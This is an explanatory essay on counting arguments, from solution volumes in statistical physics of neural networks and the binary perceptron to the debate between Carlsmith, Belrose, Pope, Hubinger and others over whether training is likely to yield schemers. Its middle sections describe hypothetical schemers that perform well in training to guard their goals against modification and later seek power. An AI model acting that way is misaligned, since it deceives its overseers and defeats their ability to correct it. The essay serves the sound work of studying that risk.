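# Typical and rare solutions in statistical physics, and what they imply for counting arguments about misaligned goals

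## Solutions, volume and what counts as typical

A counting argument predicts how a process will turn out from how many of its possible outcomes share some property. In AI safety, the process is training an AI system and the property concerns the system's goals. Many different goals could produce good behaviour in training. According to the argument, if most of them are unintended, training will probably instil an unintended goal. The best-known version concerns schemers, models that would behave well in training to gain power later for their own goals. Statistical physicists have been counting the possible outcomes of training since the late 1980s, in neural networks simple enough to allow it. In the case they know best, the binary perceptron (a single artificial neuron whose weights are all +1 or −1), efficient algorithms reach outcomes so rare that a random draw would practically never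 produce one.

### Weights, loss and solutions

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The last layer produces the output. A network with N weights has an N-dimensional parameter space, in which each point is one complete setting of the weights.

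The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, starts from random weights. At each step, it takes a new small batch of examples, computes which change to the weights would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. A solution is a setting of the weights that fits all the training data, or that keeps the loss within a stated limit.

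Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. Such a network has a great many solutions, which can give different outputs on any input outside the data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied a case small enough to count. Their network takes seven bits and returns one, so it has 128 possible inputs, and they trained it on 64 of them. The outputs on the other 64 don't affect the fit, so 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, functions match the training data perfectly. When they trained the network with a variant of SGD from 1000 different random settings, they got many different functions.

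*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same ambiguity in systems that people use, including ones for computer vision, medical imaging and language processing. A single training procedure could return many models that scored equally well on held-out test data but could behave very differently in deployment. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models trained with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. The predictions converged early in training and then sharply diverged. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. So a network may have an enormous number of solutions and still give fairly similar results from one run to the next.

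### Why a count needs a measure

To say what share of the solutions has some property, we have to decide how much each solution counts. We do this with a measure, a rule that assigns a size to every region of parameter space. The volume of a set of solutions is the size the measure assigns to it. If the weights can take only finitely many values, the obvious measure counts every setting of the weights once, so the volume of a set is the number of solutions in it. The choice of measure matters even in this case, as a network with two weights shows.

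Take f(x) = w1·w2·x, where each weight may be −1, 0 or 1. There are nine settings and only three functions.

| Function | Settings (w1, w2) | Share if all settings count equally | Share if each weight is 0 one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 5/9 | 19% |
| f(x) = x | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2/9 | 40.5% |
| f(x) = −x | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 2/9 | 40.5% |

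Suppose the training data are a single example, input 0 with output 0. All nine settings are solutions, and the three functions disagree at every other input. A uniform draw over the settings yields the zero function with probability 5/9. A uniform draw over the functions yields it with probability 1/3, and the last column gives a third answer. The zero function's share of the solutions is undefined until somebody picks a measure, so none of these answers is the true share.

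Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, coined the term parameter–function map for the rule that takes each setting of a network's weights to the function it computes. To measure how uneven the map is, they drew up to 10^10 random settings for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and counted how often each function appeared. Functions with short descriptions appeared far more often than the rest. The curve they fitted to the counts implies that the probabilities of the 2^128 possible functions span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because 10^10 draws can directly show only about ten orders of magnitude, but the observed probabilities are also far from uniform.

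Some of the redundancy in the map comes from symmetry. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their weights, gives a different point in parameter space but the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many such transformations. One of them applies to any two-layer linear network. In the toy network, which is the smallest case, it flips both signs and turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1). This is why f(x) = x and f(x) = −x each have two settings, and it gives neither function a larger share than the other. The zero function has a larger share for a different reason, which is that once one weight is 0 the other can be anything.

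That second effect grows quickly with size. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) use it to bound how many settings of a large network reproduce a smaller one. For example, a network with 10 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 1000 incoming and 100 outgoing weights. It computes the same function as a network with the same inputs and 2 hidden neurons if it contains that network's 20 incoming and 2 outgoing weights and its other 98 outgoing weights are zero. The remaining 980 incoming weights then have no effect on the output, so if each weight has Q possible values, at least Q^980 settings compute this function. A function that needs all 100 neurons has no such free weights. The construction fails for continuous weights, because the settings in which 98 weights are exactly zero have no volume. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) fix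 this by letting every weight vary slightly around its intended value, and prove that the near-equivalents of one small network still occupy an exponentially large volume.

The bias depends as much on how the network is written down as on the functions. If the toy network is rewritten as f(x) = v·x, with a single weight v in {−1, 0, 1}, each of the same three functions gets a third of the possible weight settings. Buzaglo and colleagues make the same point with functions described by strings of bits. When every string has the same length and the bits after an end marker do nothing, short descriptions get a large share of the strings. This advantage disappears if the strings stop at the marker.

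How functions are weighted matters when forecasting the outcome of training. Mingard and colleagues considered a learner that picks uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit their training data. It does no better than chance on the 64 unseen inputs, because half of the functions output 0 and half output 1 at each of them. SGD does much better than chance when the target function is simple, so someone who counted functions equally would have wrongly predicted that it would fail. Mingard and colleagues got a prediction close to the actual results by weighting each function by the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes it.

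No uniform probability distribution exists over weights that can take any real value, so researchers have to choose another way to measure volume. Some confine the weights to a box or a sphere. Others use the distribution from which training draws its starting weights, often a Gaussian bell curve. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) shows why ordinary volume can fail. In its digit-recognition example, several pixels were blank in every validation image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without changing the network's behaviour on those images. The region of equivalent settings therefore had infinite ordinary volume, but its volume under the Gaussian measure is finite. Researchers must also choose the Gaussian's width. In a network with tanh neurons, Mingard and colleagues found that widening it weakened the preference for simple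 functions, and that training from the wider distribution gave markedly worse generalisation on simple targets.

### Exponential counts

Solution counts in large networks are too big to compare directly, so physicists work with their logarithms. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2023) defines the volume of solutions as an integral over all weight settings, under a stated measure, of an indicator that is 1 where the setting satisfies every training example and 0 elsewhere. When the number of weights N is large, this volume behaves like e^(Nφ). The entropy density φ is the natural logarithm of the volume (or, for discrete weights, of the number of solutions) divided by N.

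Consider a network with N = 1000 weights and two classes of solutions, one with an entropy density of 0.30 and the other with 0.20. The first class has e^300 members and the second has e^200, so the first is about 3 × 10^43 times as large. A uniform draw from the two classes combined would, in practice, never produce a member of the second class, even though that class has about 7 × 10^86 members.

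Small differences in entropy density produce large differences in volume. If two classes of solutions differ by 0.01, the ratio of their volumes is about 22,000 at N = 1000 and e^10,000 at a million weights. Conversely, making a class a million times larger raises its entropy density by only 0.014 when N is 1000, and by next to nothing in a network of realistic size. The class with the highest entropy density therefore often takes up nearly the whole volume, and multiplying the size of another class by an ordinary factor doesn't change that.

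These are volumes of classes, and a class may be scattered across parameter space in many separate pieces. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a class can have the largest volume even if each of its pieces is small, as long as there are enough of them.

### Typical and rare

A typical solution has the properties that almost all solutions share under the stated measure. A rare solution, which physicists also call atypical or subdominant, belongs to a vanishing fraction of the set. Both definitions depend on the measure, so a solution can be typical under one measure and rare under another.

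Strings of binary digits show how far apart two measures can pull. Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, works out the probability that a fraction r of n fair random digits are ones. For large n it is roughly e^(−nI(r)), with

I(r) = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The function I is zero at r = 1/2 and positive everywhere else, so any other fraction of ones becomes exponentially unlikely as the string grows. At r = 0.6 it equals about 0.020, so for 1000 digits the formula gives a probability of about e^−20, or 2 × 10^−9. The exact probability of at least 600 ones is smaller, about 10^−10, because the formula leaves out factors that vary more slowly than the exponential.

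If the digits instead come from a source that gives ones 60% of the time, the number of ones falls between 550 and 650 in about 99.9% of runs. Strings with at least 600 ones still make up the same tiny fraction of the 2^1000 possibilities, but the process that picks among them has changed. It rarely produces balanced strings, and the probability of 500 ones or fewer is about 10^−10. Someone who counted the strings correctly but assumed a fair source would be wrong about almost every draw. A bias of only ten percentage points per digit is enough to cause this.

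SGD also selects among solutions, but there is no general reason to suppose it does so uniformly. It follows the slope of the loss from wherever it starts, which may lead it repeatedly to a region that a uniform draw would miss. When does the volume of a class of solutions predict how often training ends in it?

In one trivial case, volume predicts the result of training exactly. Every setting of the toy network already fits the example "input 0, output 0", so a method that changes the weights only to reduce the loss leaves them where they started, and each function's share of the trained networks equals its volume under the starting distribution. Once training has to move the weights, the prediction needs an assumption about how it moves them. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". A weaker, much-debated assumption is the volume hypothesis,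 which holds that networks generalise because solutions that generalise well fill most of the low-loss volume, and that the optimizer is secondary. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) set out to reconcile experiments that supported the hypothesis with others that contradicted it. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, and proves that the hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width.

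## The counting argument for misaligned goals and what it counts

The volume hypothesis is about how well networks generalise. The counting argument about schemers applies similar reasoning to goals, but the people who make it rarely say which measure they mean. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) stated it most fully in *Scheming AIs*, and credited earlier versions to the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu. Much of his own worry about schemers comes from some argument of this kind, though he doesn't accept the simplest version.

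### Four kinds of model that score well

Carlsmith imagines training that gives a model reward for its behaviour. Reward is like loss turned upside down, in that SGD changes the weights in whatever direction raises it. The model earns its reward in episodes, which are limited stretches of activity. Suppose the developers reward it for the gold coins it gets during each episode. Four kinds of goal-directed model would then score well:

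- A training saint values the very thing the developers reward, which here is getting gold coins during the episode.
- A misgeneralised non-training-gamer values something else that closely tracks gold coins in training. It might value shiny round objects, for instance, and collect the coins without any thought of reward.
- A reward-on-the-episode seeker values the reward itself, and collects coins to get it.
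- A schemer has a goal that reaches past the end of the episode. It collects coins because scoring well now will help it gain power later.

The argument has four steps:

1. Models of the first three kinds need fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of long-term goals and still get high reward.
3. So there are, in some sense, "more" schemers than non-schemers that perform well in training.
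4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

Step 2 relies on an explanation of why scheming would help a model achieve its goal. A model that wanted the universe to contain as much hydrogen as possible would have a reason to collect gold coins if it understood that it was in training. If it scored badly, SGD would change its weights and perhaps its goal. If it scored well, the goal might survive until the model was in a position to act on it. A model with almost any other long-term goal could reason the same way. Carlsmith calls this the goal-guarding story, and Step 2 assumes that it or some alternative to it is true. If good performance doesn't protect a goal, most of those long-term goals give a model no reason to perform well, so the argument no longer has a large set of goals to count.

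A cruder argument is that most possible goals are bad for people, so training will probably produce a bad one. Carlsmith objects that this ignores how strongly training selects. Most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, yet people still build cars. The counting argument avoids this objection by comparing only models that already get high reward. Xu reaches a similar conclusion by counting differently. A capable model will pursue many things, most of them as means to something else, so for any given objective, most of the models that pursue it probably do so as a means.

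### The strict and the hazy versions

Carlsmith's doubts are about step 4. Suppose that N_s schemers and N_n non-schemers get high reward. Call the chance that training ends at a given model its reach probability, and let q_s and q_n be the average reach probabilities in the two groups. Then

P(schemer) / P(non-schemer) = (N_s / N_n) × (q_s / q_n).

The first three steps concern only the first ratio on the right. Going straight from them to the conclusion is what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument. It works only if the second ratio is close to 1, which means SGD would have to act like a uniform draw over the high-reward models. Carlsmith sees no good reason to expect that, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that could matter to SGD. One group might get slightly more reward. SGD might also have an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some models over others that fit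 the data equally well.

Carlsmith uses an analogy to argue that we can't justify the uniform draw just by saying that we don't know which models SGD favours, so each is equally likely to be a favourite. Bob went out to eat in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Someone who spreads their uncertainty evenly over restaurants will give ten to one odds that Bob ate Chinese food. But Bob may like Mexican food better, and someone who doesn't know his tastes might spread their uncertainty over cuisines instead, which gives even odds. The number of restaurants still matters, because more restaurants means more variation in quality and so a better chance of an outstanding one, but it is unclear how much it matters.

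He also asks how large a first ratio training could overcome. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer-like goals, about 10^30, for every non-schemer goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the space of possible goals, 100 such steps would cancel the ratio. A very large training run may take more than a million steps, according to a rough figure he got from a friend. In the formula, cancelling the ratio means making q_s / q_n equal to 2^−100. The halvings must therefore fall on the schemers, because halving both groups leaves the odds unchanged. And since every model in the comparison gets high reward, the selection has to come from small differences in reward or from inductive bias. Carlsmith thinks such differences could well exist, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning, for example about when to stop cooperating, and a model without that burden might do slightly better. The example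 shows that schemers needn't be the likely result even if their goals vastly outnumber the others, but he made up the 2^100, and nobody has measured how much one step of SGD narrows the space of goals.

Carlsmith holds the hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training won't select one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals matters because it makes scheming a robust possibility. Carlsmith wouldn't give the same weight to the idea that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get pay rises, which is only one goal among many. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and he suspects that it may persuade him partly because the people around him talk about scheming so much. The argument also doesn't give a probability.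 Someone who accepts it could put the chance of a schemer at 5% or at 60%, and showing that SGD doesn't draw uniformly wouldn't refute either figure.

### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, tried to show that the reasoning fails by using it to prove something false. A network overfits when it fits its training data but does badly on new data. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on data it hasn't seen. By the same reasoning, "more" networks overfit than generalise, so other things equal we should expect SGD to produce one that overfits. Many researchers once expected this. Belrose and Pope cite a popular 2006 textbook which points out that infinitely many polynomials pass through any set of training points, and that almost all of them predict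 new ones terribly.

Their numerical example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 possible problems, and the answer to each is one of 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions from problems to answers is therefore 19,999^(10^8), or about 1.10 × 10^430,100,828. The training data fixed the answers to 992 problems, so about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions fit the data perfectly.

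A function drawn uniformly from these would get each unseen problem right with probability 1/19,999, or about 5,000 correct answers out of nearly a hundred million. Belrose and Pope report that the share of fitting functions with more than 50% accuracy on new problems is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, but its logarithm is easy to estimate by the method used earlier for strings of digits. The share is roughly 10^−185,000,000, yet the trained networks generalise to new problems.

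With suitable training settings, wider networks usually generalise better than narrower ones and never worse. The parody also wrongly implies that they should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions, most of them useless on new data. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their data and fail on everything else, so an inability to compute badly generalising functions can't explain why the parody fails. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD is nothing like sampling uniformly from the functions that fit the training data. The results from the seven-bit network also support this conclusion.

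The parody works against the strict argument because it has the same form, premises that are at least as secure, and a false conclusion. Belrose and Pope also use it against the hazy argument, since one could have said just as plausibly that there are lots of ways to overfit and that the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Commenting on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith accepted the parallel with overfitting but denied that it was embarrassing. He thought it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained large networks. He returned to the example of Bob, who now lives in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Last week Bob could choose from a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. A bet on the cinema would have lost, but that seems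 a poor reason to stop thinking that Bob's next dinner out will probably be Chinese.

The golf would matter if it revealed a preference that also bears on restaurants. Similarly, SGD's success at generalising would be evidence against schemers if SGD selects for a property that schemers lack. Carlsmith asked what that property could be. It can't just be similar behaviour on training data and new test data, because a schemer would pursue its goal on both and do well for as long as doing well served that goal. Testing a network on data it hasn't seen can therefore detect overfitting, but a schemer would pass the test. If the property is simplicity, the question becomes whether schemers are simpler than other models, which is a different argument.

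Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody can't support such a low figure by itself, because it only removes one reason to expect schemers. A confident forecast that they won't appear needs evidence that q_s / q_n is small. Belrose and Pope outline some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. Carlsmith replied that such evidence, if it holds up, matters far more than the merits of counting, and that he would be glad to see it worked out.

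### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should assign equal probability to every possible outcome unless we have a reason to favour some. People make dice so that each face comes up equally often, and would use something else if dice weren't fair, so the rule's success with coins and dice is no evidence that it works elsewhere.

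The principle of indifference fails even for dice if one describes the outcomes differently. Indifference over all the three-dimensional orientations in which a die might come to rest implies that dice will regularly end up balanced on a corner. Under a coarser description, where an event either happens or doesn't, indifference gives every event a probability of 50%.

Carlsmith thought this left too much unexplained. If one of a town's 1000 inhabitants is a murderer, about 1 in 1000 seems a sensible starting estimate of the chance that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass, even though nobody designed the town to produce murderers evenly. Anyone who rejects indifference altogether has to explain why that estimate seems sensible. Part of the answer may be that people are the obvious unit for dividing up a town's population, and a detective has some idea of how a person becomes a murderer. Goals have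 no such obvious unit, and how training produces them is what's in dispute.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed saving the principle of indifference by applying it only to the first variable when one variable explains another. This could save the argument about schemers but not the parody. Suppose a trained model contains a goal slot, a component that holds its goal, and separate machinery that pursues whatever the slot contains. The goal would then explain the behaviour, so one could be indifferent over goals without being indifferent over functions.

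Belrose and Pope reject this picture. They treat talk of goals as a summary of patterns in behaviour, and they argue that SGD is unlikely to build an all-purpose goal slot, because keeping a network ready to pursue any goal takes a lot of resources when it only needs to be good at one task. Belrose later described this part of the essay as "an argument in the alternative", meaning that it matters only to people who still accept some form of indifference. Carlsmith replied that goals which people explicitly represent do seem to explain what they do. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to be there. He agreed that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if an AI system's goals are only summaries of its behaviour.

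### Goals, functions and programs

Counting models requires deciding what counts as one model. Carlsmith counts by goals. He acknowledges in a footnote that the space of possible goals isn't well defined and seems to be infinite, so it needs "an actual measure rather than a 'count'", and says he uses "count" as loose shorthand. Belrose complained more sharply about people who call the space of possible minds enormously broad, asking how they had arrived at a non-arbitrary measure on it.

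The non-schemers' goals are also hard to count. "Get gold coins" can be counted as one goal or divided into many by preferences such as large coins over small ones or near ones over far ones. One commenter on the essay raised a related objection to the first step of the argument. A capable model's picture of the world may contain many quantities that track reward closely enough to earn a high score, so the supposedly specific goals of the non-schemers might be numerous too. Hubinger agreed that treating them as a single goal had been a simplification.

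A second option is to count functions, as in the addition example. This is at least well defined when there are finitely many inputs and outputs. Belrose thought this was the natural reading of Carlsmith's argument, with functions grouped by the goals they correspond to. Hubinger replied that he had never believed in counting functions and that nobody should do it. He thought the parody showed a flaw in this way of counting but had no bearing on better ones.

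Others in the comment thread under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* found this hard to reconcile with Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. In it he sorts well-behaved models into Christs, which have the right goals built in, Martin Luthers, which look up what is right in some outside source, and Blaise Pascals, which behave well because they calculate that doing so is to their advantage. He says there is essentially only one Christ, because there is only one way to have exactly the right goals, and that there are more Luthers. As a claim about weight settings this can't be literally true, since swapping neurons alone turns one setting into a huge number of equivalent ones. Hubinger answered that he had been presenting the idea at a very high level. In the talk he had told a questioner that by "model space" he sometimes meant weights and sometimes functions.

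Hubinger recommends counting programs, and he explains why using data points that lie on a straight line. Many different programs produce the same line, because one can keep adding comments and other useless text to the shortest of them forever. He argues that it is therefore a mistake to count only one way to learn the line, against endless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary everywhere else, and conclude that memorising should win.

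The universal prior, from the theory of computation, makes this precise. It is defined using a general-purpose computer that reads its program from a tape of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A given k-bit program appears at the start of the tape with probability 2^−k, so a program one bit shorter gets twice the weight.

Another commenter gave a version with a fixed amount of memory. Suppose a network can store a file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits, and a lookup table of the training data fills half of it. The other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 files that memorise. If a program that computes the underlying pattern takes up 8000 bits, 7,992,000 bits are left free, and the files that generalise outnumber the files that memorise by a factor of 2^3,992,000. This is the same effect as that of the free weights and unused bits discussed earlier. Counting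 programs therefore predicts generalisation, whereas the parody predicted overfitting because it counted functions.

No conclusion about schemers follows from this yet. Hubinger granted, for the sake of argument, that the simplest goal leading to good behaviour is simpler than the simplest goal leading to deception, and relied on the number of deceptive goals to make up the difference. With invented figures, if the good goal takes 20 bits to describe and each deceptive goal takes 30, a deceptive goal has 1/1024 of the good goal's weight, so more than 1024 of them are needed to outweigh it. Whether there are enough deceptive goals depends on the actual lengths of the descriptions, and nobody in the exchange had a way to find those out.

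Belrose's more basic objection was that the universal prior belongs to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no physical computer can carry out and that is nothing like gradient descent. Hubinger said that he had used the prior only to show where the parody goes wrong. For a forecast, he would instead use the prior closest to deep learning that is still simple enough to reason about.

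### What counting adds to simplicity

If short programs get more weight, counting programs resembles arguing from simplicity. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds that the two arguments are the same. In a later exchange under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he asked readers to picture a goal written out in a model's memory. In terms of counting, strings such as "The goal is aardvark" and "The goal is abacus" far outnumber "The goal is helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits come next will complete it. As with the tape of random bits, each extra bit that a description specifies halves the share of possible settings that match it, so counting settings gives shorter descriptions more weight.

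Byrnes was answering Zack M. Davis, a writer on AI alignment, who had asked why the number of possible goals matters if simpler goals are more likely. In that case, Davis argued, a forecaster should look for the simplest goal that fits the training, and the many other goals seem irrelevant. Davis also thought deception was more complicated than honesty because it takes long-term planning.

Byrnes replied that every goal fits the training if the model is capable enough to scheme for it, and that leaving the goal to chance is a very simple specification. He thought that even if training did find the single simplest goal, it would almost certainly not be the intended one. He would fall back on an intuitive counting argument for this, since there are so many other goals it could be. He was assuming a powerful AI that could already plan. He allowed that deception takes more computation than honesty,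 and that a prior favouring fast programs would count against deception. Davis conceded that he had been assuming such a prior without saying so.

Carlsmith prefers to keep the two arguments separate because "simple" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that a short program would do the same thing as the network, or that the network uses few of its parameters to do it. It can also mean only that a hypothesis has a high prior probability, which he calls trivial simplicity. If most high-reward models are schemers, a uniform distribution over those models makes "SGD selects a schemer" simple in the trivial sense, but this doesn't imply that any schemer runs a simpler algorithm than a training saint does.

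He also estimates how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. Any capable model has to understand concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal is, so a schemer's goal can only be simpler in how the model marks one of its concepts as the thing to pursue. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal would save about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

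Whether this is a small advantage depends on what simplicity does in training. If simplicity matters because it frees parameters that can be used to increase reward elsewhere, saving 50 parameters gives almost no advantage. If SGD behaves like a prior that halves the probability with each extra bit, the same 50 bits make the simpler goal 2^50, or about 10^15, times more likely. Carlsmith points out that if SGD strongly prefers simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, we should expect a hydrogen-maximiser even from training that was all about gold coins. He is sceptical of that prediction, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path SGD takes through parameter space.

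### Parameters, and a point of near-agreement

The fourth option is to count settings of the weights, the space in which SGD moves. Here Hubinger and Belrose came close to agreeing. Hubinger was "very happy" with counting over a network's real parameter space, with the one reservation that nobody understands that space well enough to do it effectively. Belrose wanted the measure to be the distribution from which training draws its starting weights. She wouldn't call the result a counting argument, because the measure comes from a known fact about the training procedure rather than from indifference. She acknowledged that this might be a disagreement about words.

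She also named a candidate, the neural network Gaussian process. This is the distribution over functions that random weights produce in very wide networks, and mathematicians can calculate it. Hubinger said that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but that it is hard to get from such low-level properties to high-level ones like deception. Belrose told him to make the argument, since she had never seen anyone do so.

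With this concession, the argument about schemers loses its intuitive appeal. It is intuitive that more goals lead to scheming than to honest coin-collecting, but as one critic in the thread pointed out, the claim that more weight settings correspond to scheming is an empirical one that could easily be false. The gap between the two claims is very wide because modern networks are so large. In a network with a trillion weights, a ratio of 2^100, or e^69, amounts to a difference in entropy density of only 7 × 10^−11. If the settings that implement a typical non-schemer's goal had an entropy density just 10^−10 higher than those for a typical schemer's, their larger volume would more than make up for non-schemers' goals being outnumbered 2^100 to one. So we can infer almost nothing about volumes from even a correct count of goals. We would have to measure the volumes. *Estimating the Probability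 of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* offers a method for the region around one trained network, but nobody has a way to pick out all the settings that amount to scheming.

### Bertrand's paradox

The dispute was still going in May 2026, when a post on the forum LessWrong compared counting arguments to Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle of radius 1, and then draw a chord of the circle at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? It is longer whenever it passes within 1/2 of the centre, and there are at least three natural ways to draw it:

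- Pick two random points on the circumference and join them. If one point is at a corner of the triangle, the other must fall on the third of the circumference between the opposite corners, so the probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The point must lie in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
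- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The point must lie in an inner circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method of drawing the chord is uniform over a different quantity, so the question has no answer until someone specifies the method. According to the post, asking about a randomly chosen superintelligent AI makes the same mistake, because it doesn't specify how the AI is chosen. Describing an AI by its goals maps a complicated object onto a simple space, which can distort proportions, much as some maps make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

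The strongest reply in the comments was that the choice of space may not matter much, because almost any probability distribution over AI systems gives friendly ones a tiny share unless someone deliberately builds friendliness into it. As an example, the commenter proposed taking a gigantic network of the same general type as GPT-2 and counting every possible setting of its weights once. The commenter claimed that some fraction of the settings would give a superintelligence, and only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The author objected that this was "a counting argument about counting arguments", with all the same problems, but found the concrete version more reasonable.

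He then tested the argument on a case where the outcome is known. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, presumably very few produce one with legs, since most would produce a blob with a brain. Yet evolution has repeatedly produced clever animals with legs. An outcome that makes up a tiny share of the possibilities can still be likely if the selection process favours it, and he thought nobody yet knows how hard it is to build a process that favours friendliness.

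By the end the two sides held similar views. The author accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, which is more than Belrose and Pope allow, but thought we should give them less weight the further they are from how developers actually train AI systems. The commenter was still nearly certain that a random network would be unfriendly, but agreed that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes that starting point.

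For a neural network, part of what Bertrand's question leaves open is settled. Developers choose the distribution of the starting weights, so there is a fact about how likely a random draw is to produce a given function f. Call this probability P(f). If one keeps drawing until the network fits a training set S, the chance of ending with a fitting function f is

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / (sum of P(g) over all functions g that fit S).

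The B in P_B(f | S) stands for Bayes, the usual rule for updating a prior on data. Training starts from a single draw of the weights and adjusts them, ending at f with a second probability, P_SGD(f | S). The measure that Belrose proposed and Hubinger was willing to accept determines P_B(f | S), but forecasting what training will produce requires P_SGD(f | S). Louis (2024) presents the link between the two as a hypothesis to be tested. Under this hypothesis, a network's inductive bias comes mainly from the parameter–function map and the optimizer is secondary, as in the volume hypothesis, so the two probabilities should be close. Even a perfect measurement of how much parameter space the schemers occupy would forecast the result of training only if this hypothesis is true.

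## How the replica method counts solutions, and why typical ones are isolated

Checking whether volume predicts the result of training requires a network whose solutions have been counted, such as the binary perceptron. Physicists predicted in 1989 how many patterns it can memorise, and in 2013 and 2014 how its solutions are arranged in parameter space. Mathematicians have since proved both predictions, the second in October 2026.

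### The binary perceptron

The binary perceptron, which mathematicians also call the Ising perceptron, takes as input a list of N numbers ξ1, …, ξN, called a pattern. It outputs +1 if the weighted sum of these numbers is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each of the N weights is +1 or −1, so the parameter space consists of the 2^N corners of an N-dimensional cube.

The training data are M patterns with random entries, and a coin flip decides which label, +1 or −1, each pattern should get. With random labels there is no rule to learn, so the perceptron can only memorise. Multiplying every entry of a pattern by its label gives an equally random pattern for which the correct output is +1. A solution is then a setting of the weights with

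w1ξ1 + w2ξ2 + … + wNξN > 0 for each of the M patterns,

and Z is the number of solutions. Physicists let N and M grow together while holding the constraint density α = M/N fixed. The capacity is the value of α at which the solutions run out. Below it, a large random dataset almost always has a solution, and above it almost never.

Z varies from one dataset to the next, even in small examples. When N = 3, M = 2 and every entry is +1 or −1, a weight setting satisfies a pattern if it matches the pattern in at least two of the three places, so each pattern allows four of the eight settings. If the two patterns are identical, which happens one time in eight, then Z = 4. If they are exact opposites, also one time in eight, then Z = 0. In all other cases Z = 2, which is also the average over all datasets.

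The average is easy to find for any N and M. The settings w and −w always give opposite outputs, so each pattern allows exactly half of the settings. A given setting therefore satisfies M independent patterns with probability 2^−M, and since there are 2^N settings,

E[Z] = 2^N × 2^−M = 2^(N(1−α)).

For α above 1, this average shrinks towards zero as N grows. The chance that a dataset has any solution can't exceed the average number of solutions, so the capacity is at most 1. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, reach the same limit by counting bits, since the labels of M patterns are M random bits and N binary weights can't store more than N of them. For α below 1, the average is exponentially large, which suggests that solutions exist up to α = 1.

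### Why the average misleads

The capacity is about 0.833 patterns per weight. With 1000 weights and 850 patterns, the density is 0.85, and a random dataset has 2^150, or about 10^45, solutions on average. Yet when the number of weights N is large, nearly every dataset at that density has no solutions.

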